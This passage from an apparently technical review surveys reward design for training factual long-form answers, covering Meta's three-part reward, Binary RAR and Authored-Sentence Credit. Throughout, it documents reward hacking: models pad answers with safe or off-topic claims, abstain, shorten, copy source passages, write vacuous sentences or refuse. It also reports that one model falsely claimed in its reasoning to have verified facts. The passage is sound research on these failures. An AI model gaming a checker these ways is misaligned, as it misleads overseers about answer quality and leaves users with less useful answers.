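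### Short answers and irrelevant answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used online GRPO to train a model to write long factual answers. The model answers from knowledge stored in its weights, and only the checker can search the web.

Rewarding precision alone encourages short answers, because an answer with one correct fact scores as well as an answer with fifty and is far easier to write. Min and colleagues found that later claims in a biography are less often supported, so stopping early also helps the score. When Chen and colleagues prepared pairs of answers for a DPO version of their model, the more precise answers tended to be shorter, so they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10 percent.

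A model can also fill an answer with claims that are almost certain to be true. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. They report that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements can easily exceed 80 percent precision. To prevent this, they count only claims that are informative and that no other counted claim entails.

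Chen and colleagues considered rewarding the detail level, measured as the number of supported claims, to discourage short answers. But a model can supply detail about the wrong subject. In an early experiment, they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation. The model answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. At the extreme, a model could repeat the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and score well on both precision and detail.

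VeriScore does not penalise claims for being irrelevant. An earlier checker, SAFE, tested each claim for relevance, but Song and colleagues left that step out of VeriScore because it discarded verifiable claims.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) found a similar conflict in answers based on supplied passages. The paper combined separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76 percent longer and copied a lot of text from the passages. Without the completeness reward, they were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

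### Meta's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues give a malformed output a reward of −1. For any other answer, with F supported claims out of T, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is a smoothed version of factual precision. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, but its logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before.

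J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model as it was before this training. It first writes its own answer to the question, then compares the answer being scored with the reference. Its instructions are to judge quality and how well each answer follows the user's request, to ignore length, and not to verify any facts, so only VeriScore measures support.

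Suppose the model produces three answers to the question about Wildes. The short one says only that he was an immigration attorney. The biography makes 40 claims about him, 30 of them supported. The off-topic answer makes 40 claims about immigration law, 33 of them supported. If the judge prefers only the biography to its own answer, the rewards with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 are as follows (the claim counts are invented for illustration):

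| Answer | Precision | Smoothed precision only | With detail | With relevance | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Biography, 30 of 40 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Off-topic, 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The detail term leaves the off-topic answer in first place, and the relevance term moves the biography ahead of it. But with μ at 0.1, the judge's approval adds only about as much reward as four supported claims in an answer of this length, so an off-topic answer with 35 supported claims would still beat the biography. Also, because the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, a model could perhaps still win the comparison by answering the question well in its first paragraph and padding the rest with safe generalities.

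### Why factual scores rose as answers got worse

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
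| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision wrote the answers that GPT-4o ranked lowest. Adding the detail term raised precision by almost five points, even though a longer answer offers more chances for error. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

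If 20 of an answer's 30 claims have support, its precision is 67 percent. Adding ten safe generalities raises it to 75 percent, or 30 out of 40, without correcting any of the original errors. Any addition more reliable than the rest of the answer raises precision, so padding improves both factual scores.

The counts in the table fit this explanation. Adding the detail term to precision alone brought 8.3 more supported claims per answer and 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95 percent of the net addition had support. When the relevance term was also present, adding the detail term brought 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, so the share fell to about 66 percent. Extra detail was evidently much more likely to be unsupported when the model had to keep to the question. These figures are differences between the averages of separate training runs, so they only roughly describe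 the added sentences.

The detail level also rose under precision alone, from 23.5 to 30.0 supported claims, although nothing in the reward was meant to encourage detail. The smoothing is partly responsible. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rewrite the first term as

$$\frac{F}{T+1} = P\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

where P is the unsmoothed precision. At equal precision, an answer with more claims scores higher. A perfect answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten claims scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98. The smoothing thus removes most of the incentive to write a single safe claim, even with λ at zero.

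The smoothing has much less effect on answers that are already long. Extending an answer from 30 to 40 claims at a constant precision of 67 percent adds only 0.005 to the reward, while adding ten correct generalities to the same answer adds 0.087. The smoothing probably kept answers from shrinking to a line or two, but padding better explains their growth beyond 30 claims. Some of the rise in supported claims must also come from better answers, because the average number of unsupported claims fell by more than half.

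The explicit detail term is similarly weak at λ = 0.01. Going from 20 to 30 supported claims earns a bonus of about 0.004. The average still rose from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims, which is surprising for such a small incentive. Without margins of error, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from chance.

Adding the relevance term restored the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Raising λ to 0.1 brought the problem back. Answers then contained 44.2 supported claims each, and the win rate was below 50 percent. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and FLAME, but their attempts fell short. They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even with the relevance term. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with Meta's reward and with an all-or-nothing reward that gives no credit for additional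 true claims.

### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues chose the model rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so their main results come from a reward without the explicit detail term. They had Llama 4 write 7,000 training questions modeled on real users' requests and on LongFact benchmark questions outside the test set. They used 3,000 for fine-tuning and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

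For the fine-tuning stage, Chen and colleagues had the untrained model write ten answers to each question, each after a chain of reasoning, and kept the most precise. They gave it two worked examples to imitate. In one, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the reasoning alternates between two and six deaths at an earlier rally and settles on "multiple casualties". Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised average precision from 45.0 to 55.9 percent but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. One might expect this from examples that teach a model to leave out what it is unsure of.

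Starting from the fine-tuned model, they trained one version with DPO and another with GRPO. Each cell for a trained model gives precision followed by win rate:

| Benchmark | Untrained, precision | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.7% / 47.2% | 79.4% / 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.5% / 33.7% | 70.3% / 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.2% / 32.5% | 79.7% / 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 46.6% / 48.3% | 47.1% / 59.8% |
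| FACTORY, hard questions | 22.2% | 50.9% / 30.1% | 54.8% / 47.1% |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3% | 79.7% / 35.0% | 77.1% / 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% | 67.8% / 37.8% | 68.1% / 54.4% |

The two methods reached almost the same precision. GRPO mainly improved the win rate, and to a smaller extent the detail, with 29.0 supported claims per answer against 25.7. Chen and colleagues credit both their reward and online training, but the comparison does not separate the two, because they chose the DPO pairs by precision and ignored relevance. The GRPO run rewarded for precision alone is a fairer comparison with DPO. Its win rate was 43.5 percent, so online training seems to help somewhat by itself, and the relevance term accounts for most of the remaining gain.

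High win rates on LongFact and Biography also pull the average up to 54.4 percent. On the other four benchmarks, the average is 50.4 percent, so GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers about as good as the untrained model's. That is still a good result for a model whose precision rose by 23 points. The LongFact results may make the model look slightly better than it is, because the training questions were patterned on LongFact's.

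However, a high win rate is not evidence of accuracy. In 68 percent of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the reasoning model QwQ-32B to those of Qwen 2.5 32B, even though QwQ's precision was much lower. The relevance term can keep a model on topic, but it cannot make up for a mistake by the fact checker.

### Checking claims during training

One pass through the training data requires about 16,000 checks, because each of the 4,000 questions has four sampled answers. Running these checks one after another would take about 22 days with the original VeriScore and less than a day with Chen and colleagues' faster version.

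The original program works through an answer mostly in sequence. The faster one sends all the sentences to the claim extractor together, runs the web searches in parallel, and verifies all the claims in one batch. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B did the extraction and verification on 32 H100 processors, and the training used another 40. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later method, instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training begins.

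### No human validation

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on automatic evaluators and that a model trained against VeriScore may learn its quirks. They tried to reduce this risk in the final evaluation by replacing Llama-3.3-70B with the original VeriScore's extractor and verifier, and the small relevance judge with GPT-4o. The gains remained after both changes. But the final evaluation still extracts claims and searches Google in essentially the same way, so it would share any weakness in that procedure, such as VeriScore's bias against true but obscure claims.

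Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers. They call the cost prohibitive, citing Min and colleagues' figure of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would cost $1,600, which seems modest for a project that used 72 H100 processors. Tian and colleagues paid people to check some of their models' answers, which makes their evidence stronger.

In the paper's sample answers about Bellevue Hospital, the untrained model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there and invented an annual number of emergency visits. The trained model omitted both claims and correctly dated the hospital to 1736. A human reader might still object that it gave both the founding date and the street address twice, and added that Bellevue, "like many healthcare facilities", had played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jiang and colleagues'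 filter would remove this kind of repetition.

The trained model's reasoning about the address includes the sentence "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." The model had no search tool and had verified nothing. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so the reward did not penalise the false statement.

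## Rewarding answers that contain no contradicted claim

If a model is rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported, it can offset mistakes by adding safe generalities. Meta's three-part reward limits this with a relevance judge. Another option is to give no reward to an answer that contains a mistake, so that padding cannot make up for it. Chen, Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published such a reward in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 point if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise.

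### One check for the whole answer

Chen and colleagues took their training questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4.1 to pick questions that call for verifiable facts. Before training, they ran a Google search for each question and stored up to ten of the resulting web pages. They dropped any question with fewer than three reliable documents.

During training, a standard keyword-ranking formula (BM25) selects eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the stored pages. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages, the question and the complete answer, and returns 0 or 1 with a short explanation. Its instructions count a wrong date, name, quantity or cause as an error, but not an omission or added information that the passages do not mention.

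Checking an answer for contradicted claims takes one model call, with no claim extraction or live searches, whereas VeriScore needs dozens of calls and searches per answer. The saving is large over a typical training run, which requires 256,000 checks (2,000 steps, each with eight answers to each of 16 questions).

### Why the reward could leave other abilities intact

Chen and colleagues argue that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. The argument depends on the KL penalty, whose weight is β.

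Take a single question. Let z be the policy's chance of producing an answer that passes the check, and q the reference model's chance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into three parts:

$$\text{divergence} = \left[z\ln\frac{z}{q} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-q}\right] + z\,K_{\text{pass}} + (1-z)\,K_{\text{fail}}$$

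The part in brackets compares only the two pass rates. K_pass measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the passing answers, and K_fail does the same for the failing ones. The expected reward is z. If the policy changes the original proportions among the passing answers, the expected reward stays the same but the penalty grows. The best policy therefore keeps those proportions, and it keeps the proportions among the failing answers for the same reason.

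Only the pass rate changes, then. The best policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, which *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also derives:

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

For failing answers, the numerator is 1. Suppose a reference model answers a question in four ways, and β is 0.36, so that e^(1/β) is about 16:

| Answer | Reference model | Best policy |
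|---|---|---|
| Detailed, nothing contradicted | 15% | 60% |
| Brief, nothing contradicted | 5% | 20% |
| Detailed, one wrong date | 60% | 15% |
| Detailed, ten wrong facts | 20% | 5% |

Detailed clean answers remain three times as common as brief clean ones, so the model's clean answers have not become shorter. But the answer with one wrong date also remains three times as common as the one with ten wrong facts, because both receive the same reward.

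A reward for plain factual precision, like Binary RAR, treats all perfect answers equally, since they all score 100 percent. The two rewards differ on imperfect answers, and most long answers are imperfect. Precision gives a flawed answer more credit if the model pads it with correct claims, while Binary RAR gives it no credit, padded or not.

Real training, however, may not reach the ideal policy that the theory describes. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theory assumes the policy can take any distribution, which a neural network can't. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate can raise a policy's score more than the loss of variety lowers it. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy gives a valid answer 93 percent of the time and keeps the valid answers in their original proportions. Another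 gives a valid answer 98 percent of the time but repeats the same answer in 88 percent of cases. The repetitive policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.06.

Chen and colleagues used β values of around 0.001 to 0.003, where the danger Dymetman describes is real. At 0.003, e^(1/β) is greater than 10¹⁴⁴, so the ideal policy would almost never write a contradicted claim. The trained models still made many errors on new questions, so they were probably far from that ideal. The theory explains what the reward encourages better than it predicts where training will stop.

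The theory also applies to only one question at a time. Binary RAR's training questions were requests for facts, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its skills in mathematics or programming, and those have to be tested.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. In the table, the long-form rate is the share of claims that FActScore marked as unsupported, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other entities. The short-form rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure entities, and GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 picks the model's answer over a fixed reference answer, adjusted for length.

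| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| General quality judge as reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rates and almost no effect on AlpacaEval scores. Its long-form result is more convincing because the test checks each claim for support, which is closer to the VeriScore reward than to Binary RAR's own. Binary RAR's long-form lead over VeriScore came almost entirely from biographies, where its hallucination rate was 45.8 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for VeriScore. On WildHallucinations, the rates were 29.2 and 29.5 percent.

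The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore dropped from about 21 to 5.

Binary RAR's advantage in preserving skills lies mainly in open-ended chat. Chen and colleagues ran ten general benchmarks, two of which, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, test chat. On the other eight, which cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the average was 67.8 before training, 68.8 after Binary RAR and 67.4 after VeriScore, so neither reward did much harm. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell two points after Binary RAR and rose 1.5 after VeriScore.

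The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by a similar amount on long answers, from 66.2 to 37.7 percent, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly. Its short-form rate fell from 68.7 to 41.9 percent.

### How the model learned to abstain

The reply "I don't know" contradicts no document, so Binary RAR gives it the same reward as a correct answer, whereas an outcome-only reward would give it nothing. Qwen3 could already express uncertainty before this training, so the reward could reinforce that behavior.

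The published error rates and accuracies imply these changes for Qwen3-8B:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model's share of correct answers fell by 2.4 points after training, while its share of wrong answers fell by 44.4. The tradeoff was worse on GPQA, where correct answers fell by 4.6 points and wrong ones by 21.7. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, the trained model did as well as the original on both PopQA (20.6 against 20.2 percent) and GPQA (48.8 against 48.2 percent). The training therefore made the model decline more questions without reducing its knowledge.

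But this reward favors abstaining whenever the model might be wrong. A model with a 90 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.9 points for answering and a full point for abstaining. A policy that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect reward. TruthRL avoids this by giving abstention less credit than a correct answer. Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to stop the model from abstaining too much.

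In theory, this reward should not make any correct answer less likely, because the ideal policy multiplies the probability of passing answers by a factor that is never below 1. The small drop in correct answers is a sign that actual training did not follow the theory. One likely reason is that a model cannot always tell which of its answers are wrong, so it learns to abstain on a whole class of questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

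### Was VeriScore a fair opponent?

How strongly the fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 counts against claim-by-claim rewards depends on whether Chen and colleagues' version of VeriScore had a relevance term. The Meta group had seen a similar problem when it rewarded precision alone, and fixed it by adding such a term.

The supported-claims reward that Binary RAR was compared with appears not to have included a relevance term. The Binary RAR paper describes this reward as the percentage of supported claims, and the published prompts for it cover only extracting and verifying claims. The paper also reports that the model exploited the reward by adding true but irrelevant information, which a relevance term is meant to prevent. The result shows that Binary RAR preserves chat quality better than a reward for supported claims alone, but not that it would beat Meta's complete reward.

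The two runs also differed in length. Chen and colleagues stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps because the model's usefulness was declining, while other runs typically lasted 2,000. More training might have reduced hallucination further, but the model would probably have done even worse on AlpacaEval.

*Only Say What You Know* comes closer to the missing comparison. It trained five models with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward that included terms for detail and relevance, then measured precision, recall and the combined F₁ score with VeriScore. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over five benchmarks were:

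| Training | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore with detail and relevance | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |

Binary RAR made the answers slightly more precise and slightly less complete. The combined score, F₁, differed by no more than 0.7 points between the two rewards for any of the five models.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8 to 54.2 percent, but in *Only Say What You Know* precision went from 30.7 to 29.6 percent. The two papers used different checkers and training questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The training setup in *Only Say What You Know* is a more likely explanation than a weakness in Binary RAR, because the VeriScore reward did just as little for Qwen3-8B there. Meta had raised its own model's precision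 by 23 points with a similar reward. *Only Say What You Know* also proposed its own method, so the researchers had less reason to tune the rewards they compared it with.

These results also do not settle the question about chat quality. VeriScore's recall counts supported claims even when they are irrelevant, so it would not detect the kind of padding that seems to have lowered the AlpacaEval score.

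### When the documents are silent

Binary RAR penalises claims that the retrieved passages contradict, but not claims that merely lack support. If no retrieved passage discusses ageing and aspirin, the correct aspirin answer with the invented claim about ageing earns the full point, as it would under an outcome-only reward.

This could happen often. In the VeriScore study, annotators had search results for each individual claim, yet those results left many claims undecided and contradicted very few. Binary RAR's checker instead gets at most about 4,000 tokens of text from a search for the question as a whole. The further an answer goes beyond the obvious facts, the less likely that text is to mention its claims.

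Even so, the trained model made far fewer unsupported claims when scored by a test that does require support. This may be because the model cannot predict which of its doubtful claims the documents will contradict, so it learns to leave out doubtful claims in general. The method suits biographies because web pages about a person usually give the dates, places and jobs that a model tends to get wrong. The incentive would be weaker on subjects with few documents. A model could also learn to favor made-up claims that are hard to look up, although Chen and colleagues do not report this.

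Requiring support for every claim would close the loophole, but the model might then learn nothing. Before training, about 21 of the 30 claims in an average biography were unsupported, so a fully supported biography would have been extremely rare. A GRPO group in which every answer scores zero gives no training signal.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports this problem with a pass-or-fail reward for medical answers. Only 21 of 6,000 answers received a reward above zero, and an answer that scored 0.92 on the underlying rubric received zero, the same as the worst answer. At that rate, if passes were spread at random, about 98 percent of groups of six would contain no passing answer. Rewards with partial credit gave 62 percent of answers a score above zero. Binary RAR's tolerance of unmentioned claims is a weakness, but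 it probably also helps make such a strict reward trainable.

### The advantage of saying less

Every claim is another chance to fail the check. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being contradicted, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims passes is 0.95ⁿ:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |

Errors in real answers tend to cluster, for example when a model confuses two people with the same name, so long answers may pass somewhat more often than this. But shorter answers would still have an advantage.

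Short answers keep their advantage even when training preserves the proportions of error-free answers. Suppose the reference model writes 10-claim and 30-claim answers equally often. About 74 percent of the answers that pass are short. A policy that followed the theory exactly, never writing a failing answer and keeping the passing ones in their original proportions, would therefore give the short version about three-quarters of the time, up from half.

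In an experiment with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers that rarely contained errors, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their larger model, so the safe value probably varies between models, and anyone using the method would have to find it by testing.

The reward itself favours short answers, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from giving them. It is therefore important that the reference model already writes good, detailed answers. The experiment with the weak penalty contradicts the lay summary of the ICML paper, which states that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers."

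Chen and colleagues also tried three other rewards. The first was the percentage of claims that the evidence did not contradict. This reward avoids penalising claims for poor search results, but the model learned to add correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Checking for contradiction instead of support evidently doesn't prevent padding if the answer can still earn partial credit.

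The second form replaced the checker's 0 or 1 with a 0-to-10 rating of its confidence that the answer contained no errors. The model then learned to write in styles that the checker happened to rate highly. A yes-or-no verdict gives a model less opportunity to do this, because a change in style affects the reward only if it changes the verdict.

The third form gave 1 point to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and nothing to the rest. This also made the answers less useful, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a binary reward works best when the checker judges the answer as a whole. But this reward is much more lenient than Binary RAR. If the score is the share of supported claims, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 20 fails, but it passes with 13 out of 25 if the model adds five safe, general claims. A version that required every claim to be supported would have been a better test,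 because it would separate the effect of the all-or-nothing rule from that of judging the answer as a whole.

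## Answers that copy their sources

Meta's reward and Binary RAR train models to answer from memory, so only the checker is given the evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation, the passages are in the model's prompt, and the model can pass a support check by copying them. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) anticipated this in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. In early experiments they added a length reward, partly to stop their model from pasting the passage in as its answer, but it made no significant difference to performance. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much models copy and designed a reward that credits only sentences the model writes itself.

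### Why copying raises the score

A sentence copied from the passages nearly always passes a support check, because the passages already contain it. Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are. The rest of such a sentence can still be wrong. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported text, 1.9 percent of copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2 percent of those the models wrote themselves.

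This difference gives a model a way to raise its reward without writing any better. Suppose a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, and the passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the self-written ones. The reward, which is the share of all sentences with support, is then

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the RAGTruth labels, s_a is 0.878 for the model's own sentences and s_c is 0.981 for copied ones, so R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ, where ρ is the copied share. If the model increases that share from 20 to 80 percent, the reward rises from about 0.90 to 0.96. If it kept copying 20 percent, it would have to cut the error rate of its own sentences from 12.2 to about 4.5 percent to get the same gain.

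The calculation assumes that both support rates stay constant as copying increases, but real answers show the same pattern. Pham and colleagues had four open models answer each question eight times. Among answers to the same question, those with more copied text earned higher rewards, for every model and every set of questions.

A copied passage may not answer the reader's question. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that search engines with more precise citations gave answers that people rated less useful (correlation −0.96). Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, and it sometimes copied irrelevant statements from the pages it cited. The correlation is based on only a handful of search engines, but the examples make it fairly clear that copying made the answers less useful.

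### From copying to empty sentences and refusals

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to maximise the share of supported sentences. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that require long answers. Exact match is the share of the short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
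|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers got much worse. By the end of training, 81 percent of them contained no sentence that the model had written itself.

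Llama-3.1-8B reached the same result while copying very little. It instead wrote sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5. Pham and colleagues call a self-written sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it with the question as the only evidence. For example, a question about a song already implies that there is a song.

A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Binary RAR also depends on a KL penalty, but it gives every error-free answer the same reward, so copying brings no advantage among answers that pass. Copying does bring an advantage when the reward is the share of supported sentences. In theory, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the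 reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 0.04, as in these experiments, the factor for an answer that scores 0.96 is about 4.5 times the factor for one that scores 0.90. A larger β would weaken the incentives to copy and to improve equally.

The copy penalty is proportional to the share of copied words and is set so that a copied sentence earns no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8 percent, but the model declined to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. A refusal such as "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, and the checker must usually have accepted it as supported. The reward was higher than 35.5, the most it could have reached if refusals had failed the check. Many refusals probably also count as empty sentences, so the 67.4 percent figure for empty sentences overlaps with the refusal rate.

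Some refusals are correct because the passages lack the answer. But across all four models and five question sets, 47 percent of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

Pham and colleagues also tried DPO, with the better-supported answer in each pair as the preferred one. Copying rose from 38.8 to 53.4 percent. It still rose to 44.9 percent when the two answers in each pair contained almost equal amounts of copied text.

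### One advantage for the whole answer

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's shared advantage cannot single out the parts of an answer that earned the reward. A copied or empty sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely, along with the rest of the answer.

Pham and colleagues counted how often GRPO would reinforce each kind of sentence in answers from the untrained models. They left out sentences whose answer scored exactly the group's average, since GRPO does not change the probability of those. Of the rest, GRPO would reinforce 72.0 percent of the copied sentences, 58.8 percent of the empty ones, and 75.5 percent of the supported, informative sentences the models wrote themselves. It would reinforce only 20.7 percent of the unsupported ones. The shared advantage therefore discourages unsupported sentences,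 but it hardly distinguishes copied sentences from supported, informative ones the models wrote themselves.

Scoring each sentence separately would not fix this by itself, because a copied sentence would still pass the support check. FSPO, the step-by-step method from Li and Ng, has this gap. So does the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which cuts off a chain of reasoning at a sentence the context does not support and has the model continue from the sentences before it. When Pham and colleagues tested a plain sentence-level reward, every model copied more than it had before training, on every set of questions.

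### Authored-Sentence Credit

Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. A sentence has to pass three tests to earn credit:

- Fewer than half of its words are copied.
- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages, with a probability p above 0.5.

A sentence that fails any test earns 0 credit. One that passes all three earns 1 + log₂ p, which rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1, so a sentence earns more when the checker is more confident about it. A sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit of all sentences across the group's sampled answers, with the difference divided by the standard deviation.

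Here is how this works for two short answers to the aspirin question. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | p | GRPO advantage | Credit | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: a sentence copied from the study | 0.99 | +1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Answer 1: "Low-dose aspirin can be taken daily." | 0.98 | +1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Answer 1: "First strokes were about as common with aspirin as with placebo." | 0.95 | +1 | 0.93 | +1.31 |
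| Answer 2: "Bleeding inside the skull was more frequent with aspirin." | 0.90 | −1 | 0.85 | +1.13 |
| Answer 2: "Aspirin stops acting on the blood after the age of 70." | 0.10 | −1 | 0 | −0.82 |

All three sentences in the first answer pass the support check, so GRPO reinforces all of them. In another answer, GRPO discourages the true sentence about bleeding because of the invented sentence next to it. ASC reinforces only the two informative sentences that the model wrote itself.

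Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, empty or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. This follows because the same increasing formula turns every sentence's credit into its advantage, and a sentence that fails a test for any of these faults gets the lowest possible credit.

The guarantee covers only sentences that fail a test. If every sentence in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that question. A sentence that passes every test can still have a negative advantage if the checker assigns it lower confidence than the others. The guarantee also takes the checker's verdicts as given, so an invented sentence that the checker accepts is rewarded like any other.

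The copy test only matches strings of words, so light rewording can defeat it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what Linux is. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote that Linux "has become increasingly popular over the last several years". Its sentence closely follows a passage, and 11 of its 21 words are copied. After ASC training, the model wrote that Linux "has gained significant popularity over the last several years". Now 10 of the 21 words match, so the sentence counts as self-written, even though it means the same thing and uses nearly the same words.

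This does not seem typical. After training, 9.2 percent of the self-written sentences fell just under the threshold, down from 11.3 percent. Close paraphrases also became rarer in most of the tests.

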